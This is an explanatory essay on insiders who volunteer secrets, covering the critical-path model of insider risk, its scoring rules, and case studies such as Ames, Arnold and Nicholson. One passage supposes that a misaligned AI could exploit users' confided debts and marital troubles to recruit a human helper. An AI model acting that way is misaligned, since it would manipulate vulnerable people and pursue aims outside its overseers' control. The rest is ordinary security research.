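# Personal crises and the critical-path model of insiders who volunteer secrets

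## What does it mean for an insider to volunteer?

Espionage in its classic form means passing protected national security information to a foreign government. The person who passes it is usually an insider, someone whose job or contract gives them authorized access to an organization's information, systems or premises. Some insiders spy because a foreign intelligence officer, a friend or a relative persuaded them to. Others, called volunteers, decide on their own to offer secrets they already hold and look for someone to take them. The slang term for a volunteer is "walk-in", which the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines as a person who walks into an official building and either asks for asylum or offers to go on working in place.

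The official American definition of an insider, given in *Defining Insider Threats* by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is broader than the everyday one because it includes people who once had authorized access and no longer do. Former access can matter a good deal, as in a case described in Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer, retired early in 1989, resented the terms, and took home classified documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs. He later offered them for $100,000, on five occasions, in what proved to be an FBI sting.

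The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes a security clearance as a government's formal finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. A clearance does not by itself give access to any file. Among the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 44% held no current clearance when they started. Some of them relied on accomplices or memory, and others on theft, lies or papers they had kept from an earlier job.

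An insider volunteers when he or she makes the first approach to an outsider, whereas a recruited source is approached by the outsider. The difference fades later, because both kinds of source usually end up with a handler, the intelligence officer who manages them. Aldrich Ames, a career CIA officer, is the best-known volunteer. He charged a Soviet embassy official $50,000 for the names of two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI. A month later he volunteered far more, including what he knew about CIA operations in Moscow, and he then spied for nine years. According to Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, Ames chose to betray the American sources in Russia who were in a position to expose him, and the Soviet authorities executed all but one of them.

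### Access, a reason and a recipient

To volunteer, an insider needs access to something worth having, a reason to act, and a recipient willing to take it. Brian Orr had all three, although his recipient was an undercover FBI agent. Orr was a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, with Top Secret clearances for work on the network that controls military satellites. He lost that access in 2011 and retired in response, taking training materials and technical data that could have helped someone disrupt the satellite system. He then negotiated a sale to the agent, who he believed represented China, and handed over two thumb drives for $5,000. He went to prison for 37 months.

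The recipient does not have to be an intelligence service. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on a US Navy destroyer, began writing in 2000 to a London website that promoted violent jihad. A court later convicted him of disclosing to the site's publishers the classified plan for his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf. Herbig attributes his actions to religious and political enthusiasm rather than private misfortune. Still, of the 29 volunteers who began in 1990 or later and whose method of approach Herbig could establish, 13 contacted an embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the likeliest embassies and tries to tap their telephones.

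Researchers disagree about how much of the "reason to act" is personal crisis. Wilder, a psychologist writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats an acute crisis as one of three essential elements, alongside a troubled personality and ease of opportunity, which covers both access and an interested "customer". Herbig's looser list has opportunity, the idea itself, a motive, weak inner restraints and weak outer ones, with a precipitating event only "often" present. They differ partly because Wilder deals with spies who acted mainly out of self-interest and sets aside those who acted from conscience or self-sacrifice. But Wilder and Herbig also disagree about whether a crisis is required or merely common, and only a count of cases can settle that.

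### How common volunteers are, and how anyone knows

Of the 66 Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later and whose route into espionage she could establish, 39 (about 60%) volunteered. The share was 51% for those who began between 1947 and 1979, and 64% for the 1980s, when a wave of young enlisted servicemen tried to make money from secrets and mostly failed. Among the 27 recent spies who were recruited, friends or family members brought in 11. Foreign intelligence services recruited the other 16, about a quarter of the 66.

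Herbig's 60% covers several offenses besides classic espionage: leaks to the press or public, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, breaches of export control law, and theft of trade secrets for a foreign state. Classic espionage made up 78% of the recent cases. Many of the offenders also had no clearance, so the figure is not the share of volunteers among cleared employees who commit these offenses. It does show that the person with the secrets often makes the first approach.

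Herbig's numbers come from a database kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets for about twenty years. The database covers 209 Americans between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, but some defected, died before trial, or received immunity, and were included because there was clear evidence of espionage. Over the years, several coders used a detailed codebook to record each person's age, job, clearance, motive, method of approach and sentence, among other variables, from newspaper stories, biographies and published case histories. Many entries are blank. Even marital status is unknown for nine of the 67 people in the latest group, which limits what the database can show about divorce. Herbig uses only simple counts and percentages because 209 cases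 are too few for more elaborate analysis.

She also concedes that interviews would be the better way to study timing and motive. Project Slammer, a research program that the US intelligence agencies began in 1983, interviewed imprisoned spies, more than 40 of them by Wilder's count. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes how researchers interviewed each spy, carried out a psychological assessment, and then spoke to people who had known him to learn how his private life had looked to others while he was spying. All the subjects up to that point were men, and most had volunteered. The interviews provide the spy's own account of his decision, which no newspaper file contains. But a man in prison who recalls that he had no easier way out may be describing what he felt at the time, or he may have made up the excuse afterwards. The talks with acquaintances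 are at best a partial check.

The remaining kind of evidence is the official review. After an arrest that embarrasses an agency, a legislature or an inspector often reconstructs the case at length. The Senate Intelligence Committee did this for Ames, whom the FBI arrested in 1994. Its report covers his professional and personal life before he spied, and then the conduct of the CIA, whose failures it called "numerous and egregious". These reviews are the best source on the employer's part in a case, but the reviewers already know the outcome. Wilder warns that signs that look obvious in hindsight may have been hard to read at the time, and that a case study can focus on the spy and neglect the organization around him.

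All of this evidence covers only people whom the authorities caught or otherwise identified, and Herbig says there must be other cases that nobody has uncovered or made public. The missing cases probably make the share of volunteers look higher than it is. Someone who telephones a watched embassy runs a risk at the first step that a carefully managed recruit avoids, and an FBI sting works best on a person who is already looking for a buyer. Volunteers may therefore be more likely than recruits to be arrested, though nobody knows how much more likely. The missing cases also make it hard to use the record for prediction.

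### Why the timing is different

Recruitment is slow, and the recruiter sets the schedule. An intelligence service first looks for people who have access and might be open to persuasion, a step known as spotting. An officer then builds a relationship with the candidate and asks for cooperation when the moment seems right. Personal trouble can matter here too, although the officer still chooses when to ask. Wilder notes that officers may involve themselves in a vulnerable person's difficulties and make them worse to "ripen" the target.

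When volunteers come forward depends on what is happening in their own lives, not on an outsider's choice. The trigger is perhaps a debt coming due, a failing marriage, or the loss of a post, as in Orr's case. This makes volunteers a separate problem for the people who guard secrets. Counterintelligence officers can follow a known foreign spy and see whom he meets, but before a volunteer makes contact, there is no foreign spy to follow and no meeting to observe. Surveillance of an embassy detects volunteers only when they arrive, after they have decided to act.

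Checks at hiring have a similar blind spot. Almost all of Slammer's subjects first thought of espionage after they had reached a position of trust, so even an honest answer at the job interview would have revealed no plan. The Intelligence Community Staff concluded that initial screening still mattered but that later updates and monitoring deserved more attention. This shifts the focus from the applicant's character to events in the employee's life after hiring.

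### Stressor, crisis and trigger

Writers on espionage use the terms stressor, crisis and trigger, which are easy to confuse. A stressor is any change in personal, professional or financial life that takes real effort to adjust to. This definition comes from work by the psychologist Eric Shaw and colleagues, which Herbig draws on, and it includes good changes, such as a birth, a wedding or a promotion, as well as bad ones, such as a demotion. A crisis is a problem that builds over months until the person can no longer manage it in the usual ways. A trigger is the final event that moves someone already under strain to act.

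Herbig takes an everyday example from another researcher, Terence Thompson. A couple separates, which is a stressor for both of them. For one of them, legal costs and emotional upheaval grow into a crisis over the following months. During that time the person may think about selling secrets but resist the idea. Then another lawyer's bill arrives. The bill is the trigger, and selling secrets, which once seemed unthinkable, now looks like the solution to an immediate problem.

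The sum on that bill explains very little. A colleague who saw it would have no reason for alarm, and the same bill might not have mattered a year earlier. Its effect depends on the strain already there, so a trigger is far easier to identify afterwards than at the time. A crisis lasts longer, and other people can see more of it. Crises are also much more common than espionage. Nearly everyone who goes through a ruinous divorce betrays nobody, so something besides bad luck must set apart those who do. In the critical-path model, Shaw and Laura Sellers look for that difference in how stressors combine with a person's predispositions, with concerning behaviors that others could observe, and with problematic responses by the employer.

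Until recently, only relatives, friends, colleagues or a patient foreign intelligence officer might hear about such a crisis while it was still building. Now an AI chatbot could too, if someone talks to it about debts or a failing marriage. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide to insider threats already covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. A misaligned AI, one pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, might also use what it hears to recruit a helper of its own.

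## What does the critical-path model say?

The critical-path model describes how a troubled employee becomes a danger to their organization. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist and former intelligence officer, published it with Laura Sellers in "Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks," a 2015 paper in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The name comes from a technique used in business and medicine to work out how the steps of a process depend on one another and where the process is most vulnerable. Shaw and Sellers asked what weaknesses offenders had brought to the job, what had put them under strain, what colleagues could have seen, and why employers' attempts to intervene had sometimes made matters worse.

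The model is based on past cases including espionage, leaks, computer sabotage and workplace shootings. It is therefore a general account of insiders who do deliberate harm, and it does not separate volunteers from people whom a foreign service recruited. It still suits volunteers fairly well, because it traces the act to the person's own life and workplace and does not require a recruiter.

### The components

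A predisposition is something lasting that a person brings to the job. The first type is a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgment, such as alcoholism or depression. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. But nine of the 24 said they drank more while spying, so the espionage may have caused some of the drinking.

Personality and social-skill problems range from extreme shyness to bullying and manipulation. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, lied compulsively to impress people, even when nobody could have believed the story. Earlier rule violations include crimes and breaches of an employer's policies. Police arrested John Walker for burglarizing a gas station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military. The last type is risky contacts, meaning ties to criminals,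 hackers, foreign governments or anyone else with interests opposed to the employer's. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said that police corruption involving two generations of his family "really lowered the bar" for him. This category is so wide that it can include contacts a previous job required, so a former diplomat would have one of the model's risk factors.

Stressors can be personal, professional or financial. Shaw (2023), in *The Psychology of Insider Risk*, takes the personal ones from a list of life events that Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967, and which other work has linked to physical illness. The list runs from the death of a spouse down to a change in recreation. Professional stressors include a missed promotion, an unwelcome posting, and a promotion that the person then fails to live up to. Financial stressors include foreclosure, bankruptcy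 and a spouse's lost job.

Some stressors have no obvious connection with secrets. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, told an interviewer that his mother had died suddenly and that about a year later his wife learned she had cancer. Most of his espionage took place in the three years before she died. His account conveys his strain but does not explain why it led to espionage rather than to drinking or resigning. The model offers little explanation for this, and rival psychological accounts try to provide one.

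Concerning behaviors are breaches of rules, law or professional conduct that managers or coworkers observe before the hostile act. They can involve other people, computers, security procedures, money, personnel rules, mental health or addiction, outside contacts, or travel. Pollard threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture. A few such behaviors indicate the form the later act may take. Chelsea Manning, the Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks, had earlier posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility.

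An event can belong to a different component depending on when it happened. Shaw lists Aldrich Ames's 1962 arrest for public intoxication as a predisposition because he places it before Ames joined the CIA. In 1984 Ames got so drunk at a softball game that he left sensitive materials in the park, and Shaw lists this as a concerning behavior. Both incidents are evidence of the same drinking problem, but only after the second could the CIA react to Ames as an employee.

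The fourth component, the problematic organizational response, includes an employer's inattention, lack of a process for assessing risk, inadequate investigation, or harsh steps such as summary dismissal. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whom a company fired for monitoring its executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. That may be an excuse, but the model includes the possibility that such treatment contributes to an attack. In the model, risk depends on the employer as well as the person, so two people with identical histories can act differently because one had a better manager.

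Planning comes after the four components. Shaw and Sellers treat it as the run-up to the act, and Shaw's book makes it a separate component called the "crime script". Planning includes research, rehearsal, obtaining the material, enlisting other people and covering tracks. For a volunteer it also includes finding a recipient, which may be the most visible part. Manning copied 491,000 documents from a classified system to a CD, moved them to a camera's memory card and took two weeks' leave. She told a former partner about the material and offered it to *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* before sending it to WikiLeaks.

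### Four claims about the path

Shaw and Sellers make four claims about how the components work together. A hostile act becomes more likely as factors accumulate. The factors tend to appear in roughly the order given above. Only a very small share of any workforce shows all of them. Someone who shows them all can still leave the path because of mitigators or a successful intervention by the employer.

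The claim about the order of events has the weakest support. It relies on an unpublished 2010 analysis of a database of insider cases by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University, and Shaw and Sellers list the order among the hypotheses that research could test. Shaw's book loosens the order further by allowing for employer failures at any point, from careless screening before hiring to a missed exit interview. The sequence is best read as a common pattern, since an employer who waited for each stage in order could miss many people.

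Shaw draws the path as a triangle that narrows towards the hostile act, because many people have some of the factors and few have most of them. That is plausible, but he concedes that he has no control groups to show how many people with high-risk histories never harm anyone.

The critical-path model rests on the diathesis-stress model from clinical psychology. A diathesis is a lasting vulnerability, inherited or acquired. Clinicians use the diathesis-stress model to explain why the same event can leave one person seriously depressed and another only sad for a while. A disorder appears when vulnerability and stress together exceed what the person can bear. A very vulnerable person may reach that point after a minor setback, while a more robust person may reach it only after a catastrophe, or never.

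Applied to insiders, the idea offers an explanation for why most people go through a ruinous divorce without betraying anyone. The divorce is the stress, and people differ in how vulnerable they are to it. One possible reason, Shaw suggests, is that people who have broken rules before tend to fall back on the habit under pressure, because it is a familiar way of coping. Someone without that habit has to think of the crime for the first time during a crisis.

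Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This claim is stronger than diathesis-stress thinking requires, which allows that a psychologically healthy person could break under extreme pressure. The claim is also hard to test, because the list of predispositions is so broad that a determined investigator could find at least one in almost any biography.

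### From checklist to score

Shaw first used the model as a checklist. In one case, a journalist had received an anonymous email with financial details that only senior people at a company knew, and the company had narrowed the suspects to ten executives and board members. Shaw gave each of them one point for every risk factor they had. One man stood out. He dealt with journalists as part of his job, felt underpaid, and had threatened to resign during a quarrel with the board in which his arguments closely matched the email. His writing later proved a strong match for the email's language. This was much easier than screening thousands of employees, nearly all of whom have done nothing, because the investigators already knew that a leak had happened and had only ten people to compare.

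The current scoring rule is still mostly addition. An analyst gives each item a value, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the value of an item and each w is its weight. Most of the weights are equal, but recent stressors count for more than old ones. The model's developers have not settled how quickly a stressor's effect fades, or whether the effect of some stressors, such as the death of a child, ever fades. Ames, for example, grew up with an alcoholic father and had marital and money troubles shortly before he began to spy. There is no established rule for weighing his father's alcoholism against the later troubles.

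Equal weights have a practical justification, although they are easy to criticize. The obvious alternative is regression, a statistical method that would estimate each weight from the records of people who did and did not offend. Regression needs many offenders, and even Herbig's 209 cases are too few, so the estimated weights could easily reflect accidents of the sample.

Still, the items are unlikely to matter equally. Greitzer, Purl and colleagues (2019) asked experts to judge the threat from various indicators and found that some indicators influenced their judgments more than others. The experts' beliefs may or may not match what offenders are like.

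More fundamentally, adding the scores fits poorly with the theory behind the model. Shaw and Sellers say that stressors most affect people who are already vulnerable, but in a simple sum, a divorce adds the same number of points to everyone's score. Multiplying the predisposition score by the stressor score would fit the theory better.

The choice of rule can change who looks most dangerous. For example, suppose two invented employees, Ruth and Paul, each have a predisposition score and a stressor score from 0 to 10. Ruth has a troubled history but is having a quiet year, while Paul has a milder history but is having a bad year.

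| | Predispositions | Stressors | Sum | Sum with stressors doubled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Paul | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 |

Adding the scores puts Ruth slightly ahead. Doubling the weight on stressors, which a regression might support, puts Paul ahead, and multiplying the scores makes his result more than twice hers. The developers also mention thresholds, points at which risk jumps. If risk stayed low until the stressor score reached 4 and then rose steeply, Paul would be past the threshold and Ruth well short of it.

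This difference matters a great deal for volunteers, since Paul has a personal crisis and Ruth does not. A security office that relied on the sum would look at Ruth first. But multiplication also has a flaw, because a zero in one component makes the whole product zero. An employee in a severe crisis whose file showed no predispositions would score zero, even if none appeared only because the file was incomplete. Nobody yet has the data to determine which rule is right.

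### Benedict Arnold on the path

Shaw and Sellers use Benedict Arnold as a worked example. Arnold was an American general in the Revolutionary War who plotted to hand the fort at West Point to the British in 1780. He volunteered in early May 1779, when, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arnold's Treason*, he sent for Joseph Stansbury, a Loyalist in Philadelphia, and said he was ready to join the British openly or deal with them in secret.

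Under predispositions, they list that Arnold was a daredevil and show-off who often got into fights, had been arrested for assault and disorderly conduct, had a history of smuggling, and had many personal and professional ties to British officials. The importance of the last two items depends on context. Smuggling was common among colonial merchants, and Arnold was a British subject before independence, so ties to British officials would hardly have set him apart.

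Arnold's stressors included several deaths in the family, an alcoholic father, crippling war injuries, lawsuits, professional reversals and serious money trouble. More arrived in the months before he approached the British. In February 1779 the president of Pennsylvania's executive council brought eight charges of misconduct against him, as DocsTeach's *Letter from George Washington to John Jay Regarding Benedict Arnold's Court Martial* records. By April, according to the American Revolution Podcast's *ARP219 Turning General Arnold* (2021), he had resigned as military governor of Philadelphia, bought a mansion, and married the 18-year-old Peggy Shippen. The wedding counts as a stressor here, as do the charges. Congress had dismissed most of the charges, and he hoped a quick court martial would clear him of the rest, but it was delayed.

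Arnold showed many concerning behaviors. His superiors relieved him for insubordination, he sent Congress a petulant letter about his treatment, he insulted the members of a court martial, and he asked the French for a loan. He faced a charge of abuse of power and was convicted of misdemeanors, Washington reprimanded him, and he turned down a command that Washington offered. On the organizational response, Shaw and Sellers say that Washington was apparently unaware of how disaffected Arnold had become and showed no concern when Arnold asked suspicious questions about American spies working against the British.

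Stansbury carried the offer to Major John André, an aide to the British commander. The Clements Library's *Terms of Betrayal* describes André's reply of May 10, 1779, which set out an elaborate plan for communicating. They would replace each disguised word with three numbers giving its page, line and position in the line in Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. Arnold's wife could write innocent letters to a friend, and Stansbury could add messages between the lines in invisible ink. The talks then stalled over money, and Arnold turned to defending himself at his court martial, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *For Sale* (2014).

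The dates weaken the example. The court martial gave its verdict in January 1780, eight months after Arnold's first approach, dismissing the most serious charges and recommending a reprimand for two minor offenses. The verdict and the reprimand therefore cannot have caused him to volunteer, although they may well have helped him go through with it. Shaw and Sellers date his treachery to 1780, so they count both among the warning signs that preceded it. If the treachery is dated from his first approach, the charges and the delayed trial are much better candidates for the trigger, and his record of concerning behavior before it is shorter.

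This also affects Arnold's score. Shaw reports that Arnold rated 82 before his espionage and Ames 163. If the 82 includes the verdict and the reprimand, part of it comes from events after Arnold had already offered his services. The gap between the two men also partly reflects differences in their records. Shaw says that the historical data on Arnold are limited, while Ames left better records, including many alcohol-related incidents. A score that adds up known facts will tend to be higher for someone investigators know more about, so these scores don't show that Ames was twice the risk.

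### Changes since 2015

The original article mentioned mitigating factors without listing them. Shaw's book lists 23 in four groups: self-care (such as treatment, exercise or finding another job), social support, personal resources (such as savings or religious faith) and what he calls enlightened management. In enlightened management, a supervisor knows about the problem, talks to the employee about it and sets limits. Listing these factors does not show how much any of them lowers risk. Old or minor risk factors also count for less if the person has since done well for a long time.

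The list of stressors has also grown to include organizational stressors, such as mergers, redundancies and changes of leadership, and community stressors, which affect a whole population at once (Shaw, 2024). Shaw's main example of a community stressor is the COVID-19 pandemic. He also puts social identity stress, a concept from Kris Veenstra's work, in this category. It arises when an employer's policy conflicts with moral, political or religious beliefs that are part of who the employee is, as workplace rules on masks and vaccination did for some people. This concept helps the model explain volunteers who seem to have acted from conviction, such as the Navy signalman Hassan Abujihaad.

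Community stressors also make the choice of scoring rule more important, because only multiplication reflects the idea that a shared shock does the most damage to the most vulnerable. Suppose a pandemic adds three points to everyone's stressor score. Under the plain sum, Ruth stays one point ahead of Paul. Under multiplication, her score rises from 9 to 36 and his from 20 to 32, so she overtakes him.

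Disgruntlement is now prominent in the model. Shaw defines it as a combination of anger, blame and feeling like a victim, and thinks it speeds people along the path. He has added immaturity to the predispositions, and he warns security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk. He has also begun collecting data on whether suicidal thoughts, as a sign of despair and a need for relief, can precede insider acts.

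Many of these revisions came from the experience of more than 2,000 practitioners who have taken part in training on the model. Shaw calls the revisions useful hypotheses, which is fair, because people who investigate insiders will notice things that researchers miss but mostly see cases that have already gone wrong.

There are now two scoring tools. Pathfinder, an application, takes an analyst through questions on each component and requires about two hours for a new case. After colleagues complained that this was too slow, Shaw and the psychologist Mark Lenzenweger produced a shorter index that takes about 20 minutes. Its scores correlate closely with Pathfinder's, which makes it a reasonable substitute but does not show that either tool can identify a future offender.

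### How defense agencies use the model

The US Defense Department has taught the model for years. Officials from its insider threat center explained the critical path to Defense Logistics Agency employees in September 2018 (Ryder, 2018, *Analysis center experts share 'insider' information on threats*). Other parts of the department report cases to the center when someone's behavior crosses a set threshold. The center analyzes each case, recommends steps to reduce the risk and follows the case until it is resolved, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*. A behavioral threat team gives more specialized advice.

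The same agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, adapted the model for its awareness briefing *Deter, Detect, Mitigate* (2024). The briefing keeps the four components but moves some of their contents. It lists medical and psychological problems under stressors, and adds ideological issues and problems with authority to the predispositions. It presents the model as a way to think about a colleague's situation and gives no score. It also attaches mitigators to each stage, such as stress education for stressors and a performance improvement plan for concerning behaviors. At the last stage, the mitigators include arrest and prosecution, a much broader use of the term than Shaw's, whose list includes friends, hobbies and counseling. An employee who saw both kinds of mitigator on one slide might hesitate to report a problem of their own.

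The research organization MITRE accepts this kind of use but rejects the scoring. Shaw quotes MITRE crediting the model with encouraging analysts to consider the whole person. But MITRE's *Our Approach* states that the critical path cannot be used to make predictions, detect malicious insiders proactively or generate risk scores, because nobody has validated it for those purposes. Shaw has a commercial interest in the dispute, since he founded and runs a company that sells training in the model. Demand for such training continues, and Fordham University's *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk Conference*, scheduled for November 2026, offered certification and a session on the risks of "the AI-bonded employee".

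Shaw and Sellers also suggest that an intelligence officer could use the model in recruitment, scoring a foreign official to judge whether that person might agree to spy. In Shaw's later account, a low score would mean that the target needs more cultivation, while a very high one would suggest that the target's own security service is likely to notice the new agent.

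## Why would a personal crisis lead someone to offer secrets?

Nearly everyone under strain drinks, resigns, sees a lawyer or puts up with it. The psychologists and psychiatrists who have studied spies broadly agree that the few who offer secrets in a crisis see doing so as a way out. They disagree about why it looks that way to them, and about whether the person has to be unusual to begin with.

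Most of these explanations could apply to Jeffrey Carney, a 19-year-old US Air Force linguist in West Berlin in 1983. According to Wilder, he went home on leave that year and found his father living there again, although Carney had paid for his mother's divorce. The Air Force had withdrawn his certification as a language instructor, which he blamed on his supervisors' ill will. He was also coming to terms with being gay, which could have ended his military career.

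One night, everyone Carney asked to go out with him refused. He drank alone, thought about suicide, and read an article about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to mainland China and received a parade and money. He took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie, walked across, and told the East Germans he wanted to defect. They persuaded him to go back to his base as a spy.

### Personality, crisis and opportunity

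Wilder's explanation starts with personality. She describes psychopathic spies, who feel little remorse and enjoy risk; narcissistic spies, who feel entitled to success and blame others when they don't get it; and immature spies, who act on fantasies and are shocked by the results. She thinks such traits are necessary but not sufficient, since most people who have them never commit a crime.

A crisis prompts the person to act because they feel threatened and out of control, and want to fight the situation or escape it whatever the consequences. Their attention narrows to the immediate problem, which Wilder calls "tunnel vision", and they give little thought to a prison sentence some years away. Personality and crisis also make each other worse. Someone impulsive or quarrelsome tends to lose more jobs, partners and money than other people, and each loss further weakens their already poor self-control.

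The third element, opportunity, determines whether a person can act on the impulse. Carney could reach his recipient by taxi. In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), Wilder argues that technology has changed opportunity more than the other two elements, because a would-be spy can now find a customer online. Easier contact also leaves less time for the panic to pass before the person acts.

This account of Carney is plausible but hard to disprove, because Wilder allows the crisis to be private and invisible, such as humiliation at being outperformed by colleagues. That is realistic, but it means an investigator who finds no divorce or bankruptcy can nearly always find a disappointment to count as the crisis.

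The personality requirement is also loose. Fischer reports in *Espionage* that Project Slammer's researchers found two common and almost opposite types among 30 imprisoned spies. One was manipulative and dominant, and the other was passive and lacked self-esteem. One or the other description must fit many people who have never betrayed anything. Assessors also judge a spy's personality after the arrest, when knowing about the espionage may lead them to read its callousness back into his earlier life.

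### A private sense of failure

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Virginia, puts less weight on character defects. He joined the defense teams of three spies, Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts, both FBI agents, and Brian Regan, an Air Force master sergeant. *NOIR* (Irvin, 2016) sets out the theory Charney developed from long conversations with them. The theory centers on "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". A setback that a colleague would barely notice can devastate someone who takes it as proof that he is worthless.

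Charney divides a spy's life into ten stages, of which the first three lead up to the decision. Early experiences, such as a troubled childhood, sensitize the person. Later, professional, financial and family troubles pile up until the person feels he is losing control of his life. In the third stage they combine in what Charney calls a psychological perfect storm, and espionage, which the person had never considered or had ruled out, now seems reasonable or even brilliant. It relieves the sense of failure because the person has finally acted, has outwitted the people he blames, and has found someone who values him.

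The relief and excitement of recruitment give way to remorse when the spy understands that he cannot undo what he has done. If he started spying to escape a failure, he now has a worse one as well. The remaining stages are his active career as a spy, periods of inactivity, a sense that he will soon be discovered, arrest, and brooding in prison.

Charney believes that most of these people were essentially normal and deserved trust when they were hired. Hanssen is hard to reconcile with this view. According to Wilder, a psychological evaluation for the government's damage assessment found a mixture of psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent features, and Hanssen had secretly filmed himself and his wife in bed for a friend to watch. But the same facts can often support either view. When Hanssen was arrested, he asked the agents what had taken them so long. Wilder treats the remark as grandiosity,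 while Irvin describes such bravado as a last defense of the ego by someone whose failure has just become public.

Three men are a small sample, although Charney also drew on published cases and on years of counseling intelligence employees. Charney and Irvin (2016) argue that the three saw Charney, a member of their defense team, as a supporter, and so let down their guard and gave a truer picture of themselves. They may have, but a prisoner talking to a sympathetic psychiatrist on his own side also has strong reason to present himself as a decent man overwhelmed by events. Charney feared that Pitts might kill himself, and had offered him the interviews as a way to redeem himself a little.

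Charney places the remorse stage soon after the first act of espionage, but Project Slammer found that spies displayed no remorse until after their arrest. They may have hidden it until then, or later come to believe that they had felt it all along.

### The trigger and the loop

Terence Thompson, the CIA research psychologist who gave the example of the lawyer's bill, describes a would-be spy who has considered espionage and resisted it before the trigger comes, whereas in Charney's perfect storm the idea may be new. If Thompson is right, a volunteer has usually been thinking about espionage for weeks or months and may have left signs of it.

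A trigger can give someone an idea rather than add strain. Thompson's comparison of the trigger to the last straw, usually one more bad event, doesn't describe these cases well. The article Carney read in the bar gave him an example of someone who had changed sides and been honored for it. Hanssen said he was inspired by reading FBI files on Russian agents, whose technique he thought he could improve on. An employer watching only for bad news would miss triggers like these.

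In 2006, Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the slower build-up by comparing spies with insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. According to Herbig's summary, most people in both groups had predispositions such as poor reactions to stress, strong reactions to punishment and a tendency to escalate conflicts at work. Stressful events, including sanctions by the employer, made the harmful act more likely.

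Together these findings describe a feedback loop. An employee under stress breaks a rule, and the employer punishes him. The punishment adds to his stress, and he reacts by breaking a more serious rule. Band and colleagues also found that many organizations ignored or missed violations, which suggests that violations can also escalate because someone who gets away with small breaches comes to believe that larger ones are safe.

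An example with invented numbers shows why such a loop would ruin only a few people. Suppose a missed promotion adds 10 points of stress, and each round of rule-breaking and punishment adds half as much as the step before. The rounds add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total levels off near 20. If each round adds 90% as much as the step before, the total approaches 100, and if each adds more than the step before, the total never levels off. A touchier employee or a harsher manager raises the percentage carried into each round, so modest differences between people can lead to very different outcomes.

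William Kampiles went through this cycle at the CIA. He joined in 1977, aged 22, hoping to become a case officer, but the agency gave him a desk job as a watch officer. He despised the work, clashed with his supervisor and kept asking for a transfer. The CIA formally notified him that he had to stay for two years, which made him more bitter. He smuggled out a top secret satellite manual, partly to get the supervisor into trouble, and resigned under pressure. Four months later he offered the manual to the Soviets in Athens, who paid him $3,000.

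Looking for the loop would not have identified every spy, however. Some, including Harold Nicholson, had respectable careers until the day they volunteered.

### Nicholson's divorce

Nicholson was a CIA case officer who offered his services to Russia in 1994, near the end of a tour as second-in-command of a post in Asia. He blamed the cost of a divorce. In a letter from prison, which Wilder quotes, he denied that greed had ever motivated him. He wrote that patriotism, loyalty and honor became secondary when his "true loves", his children and his future, were threatened. He argued that he had been meeting Russians for years, so a greedy man would have sold secrets far sooner.

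Nicholson had long had the opportunity, so something else must have changed by 1994. One change was his divorce. Another was the FBI's arrest of Aldrich Ames that year, from which Nicholson learned how much Moscow had paid a fellow CIA officer, and for how long. Wilder says that this prompted Nicholson's offer and that he thought his own technique was better than Ames's. The arrest explains the timing at least as well as the divorce does. Both may have mattered, with the divorce creating a need for money and Ames's example suggesting a way to get it.

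Wilder's description of his finances also doesn't fit a man ruined by divorce. His career was going well and he lived a solidly middle-class life, but he felt humiliated at having no savings and frustrated that he could not give his children a more affluent and sophisticated life. His distress may have been intense, but it was partly about wanting that life, not only about what he had lost.

His conduct at other times is harder to reconcile with the letter. In July 1985, nine years before his offer, he wrote in his journal that he was "growing extremely tired of American society", and listed its values, law, consumerism and hypocrisy. This one entry does not show that he planned to spy, but he wrote it privately and at the time, so it is better evidence of his earlier loyalties than a letter from prison.

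While serving his sentence, Nicholson persuaded his youngest son, Nathan, to collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials, which Nicholson called a pension. The FBI arrested Nathan in 2008. The 1994 crisis cannot explain this second scheme, which put at risk one of the children Nicholson said he had spied for.

### Dolce's bereavements

Thomas Dolce's account, which Fischer prints at length, is less definite. Dolce told his interviewer that he had seen a psychiatrist on and off for about three years and had gone into a hospital's psychiatric wing three or four times. The espionage began roughly two years after that, at about the time his mother died, but he was not sure which came first.

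That uncertainty matters because his mother's death can have triggered the espionage only if it came first. By his own chronology, Dolce was already spying when his wife learned she had cancer, so her illness cannot explain why he started, though it may help explain why he continued. He also said that he had come to appreciate the impact of his mother's death mainly in the past year, so he had worked out at least part of the connection afterwards.

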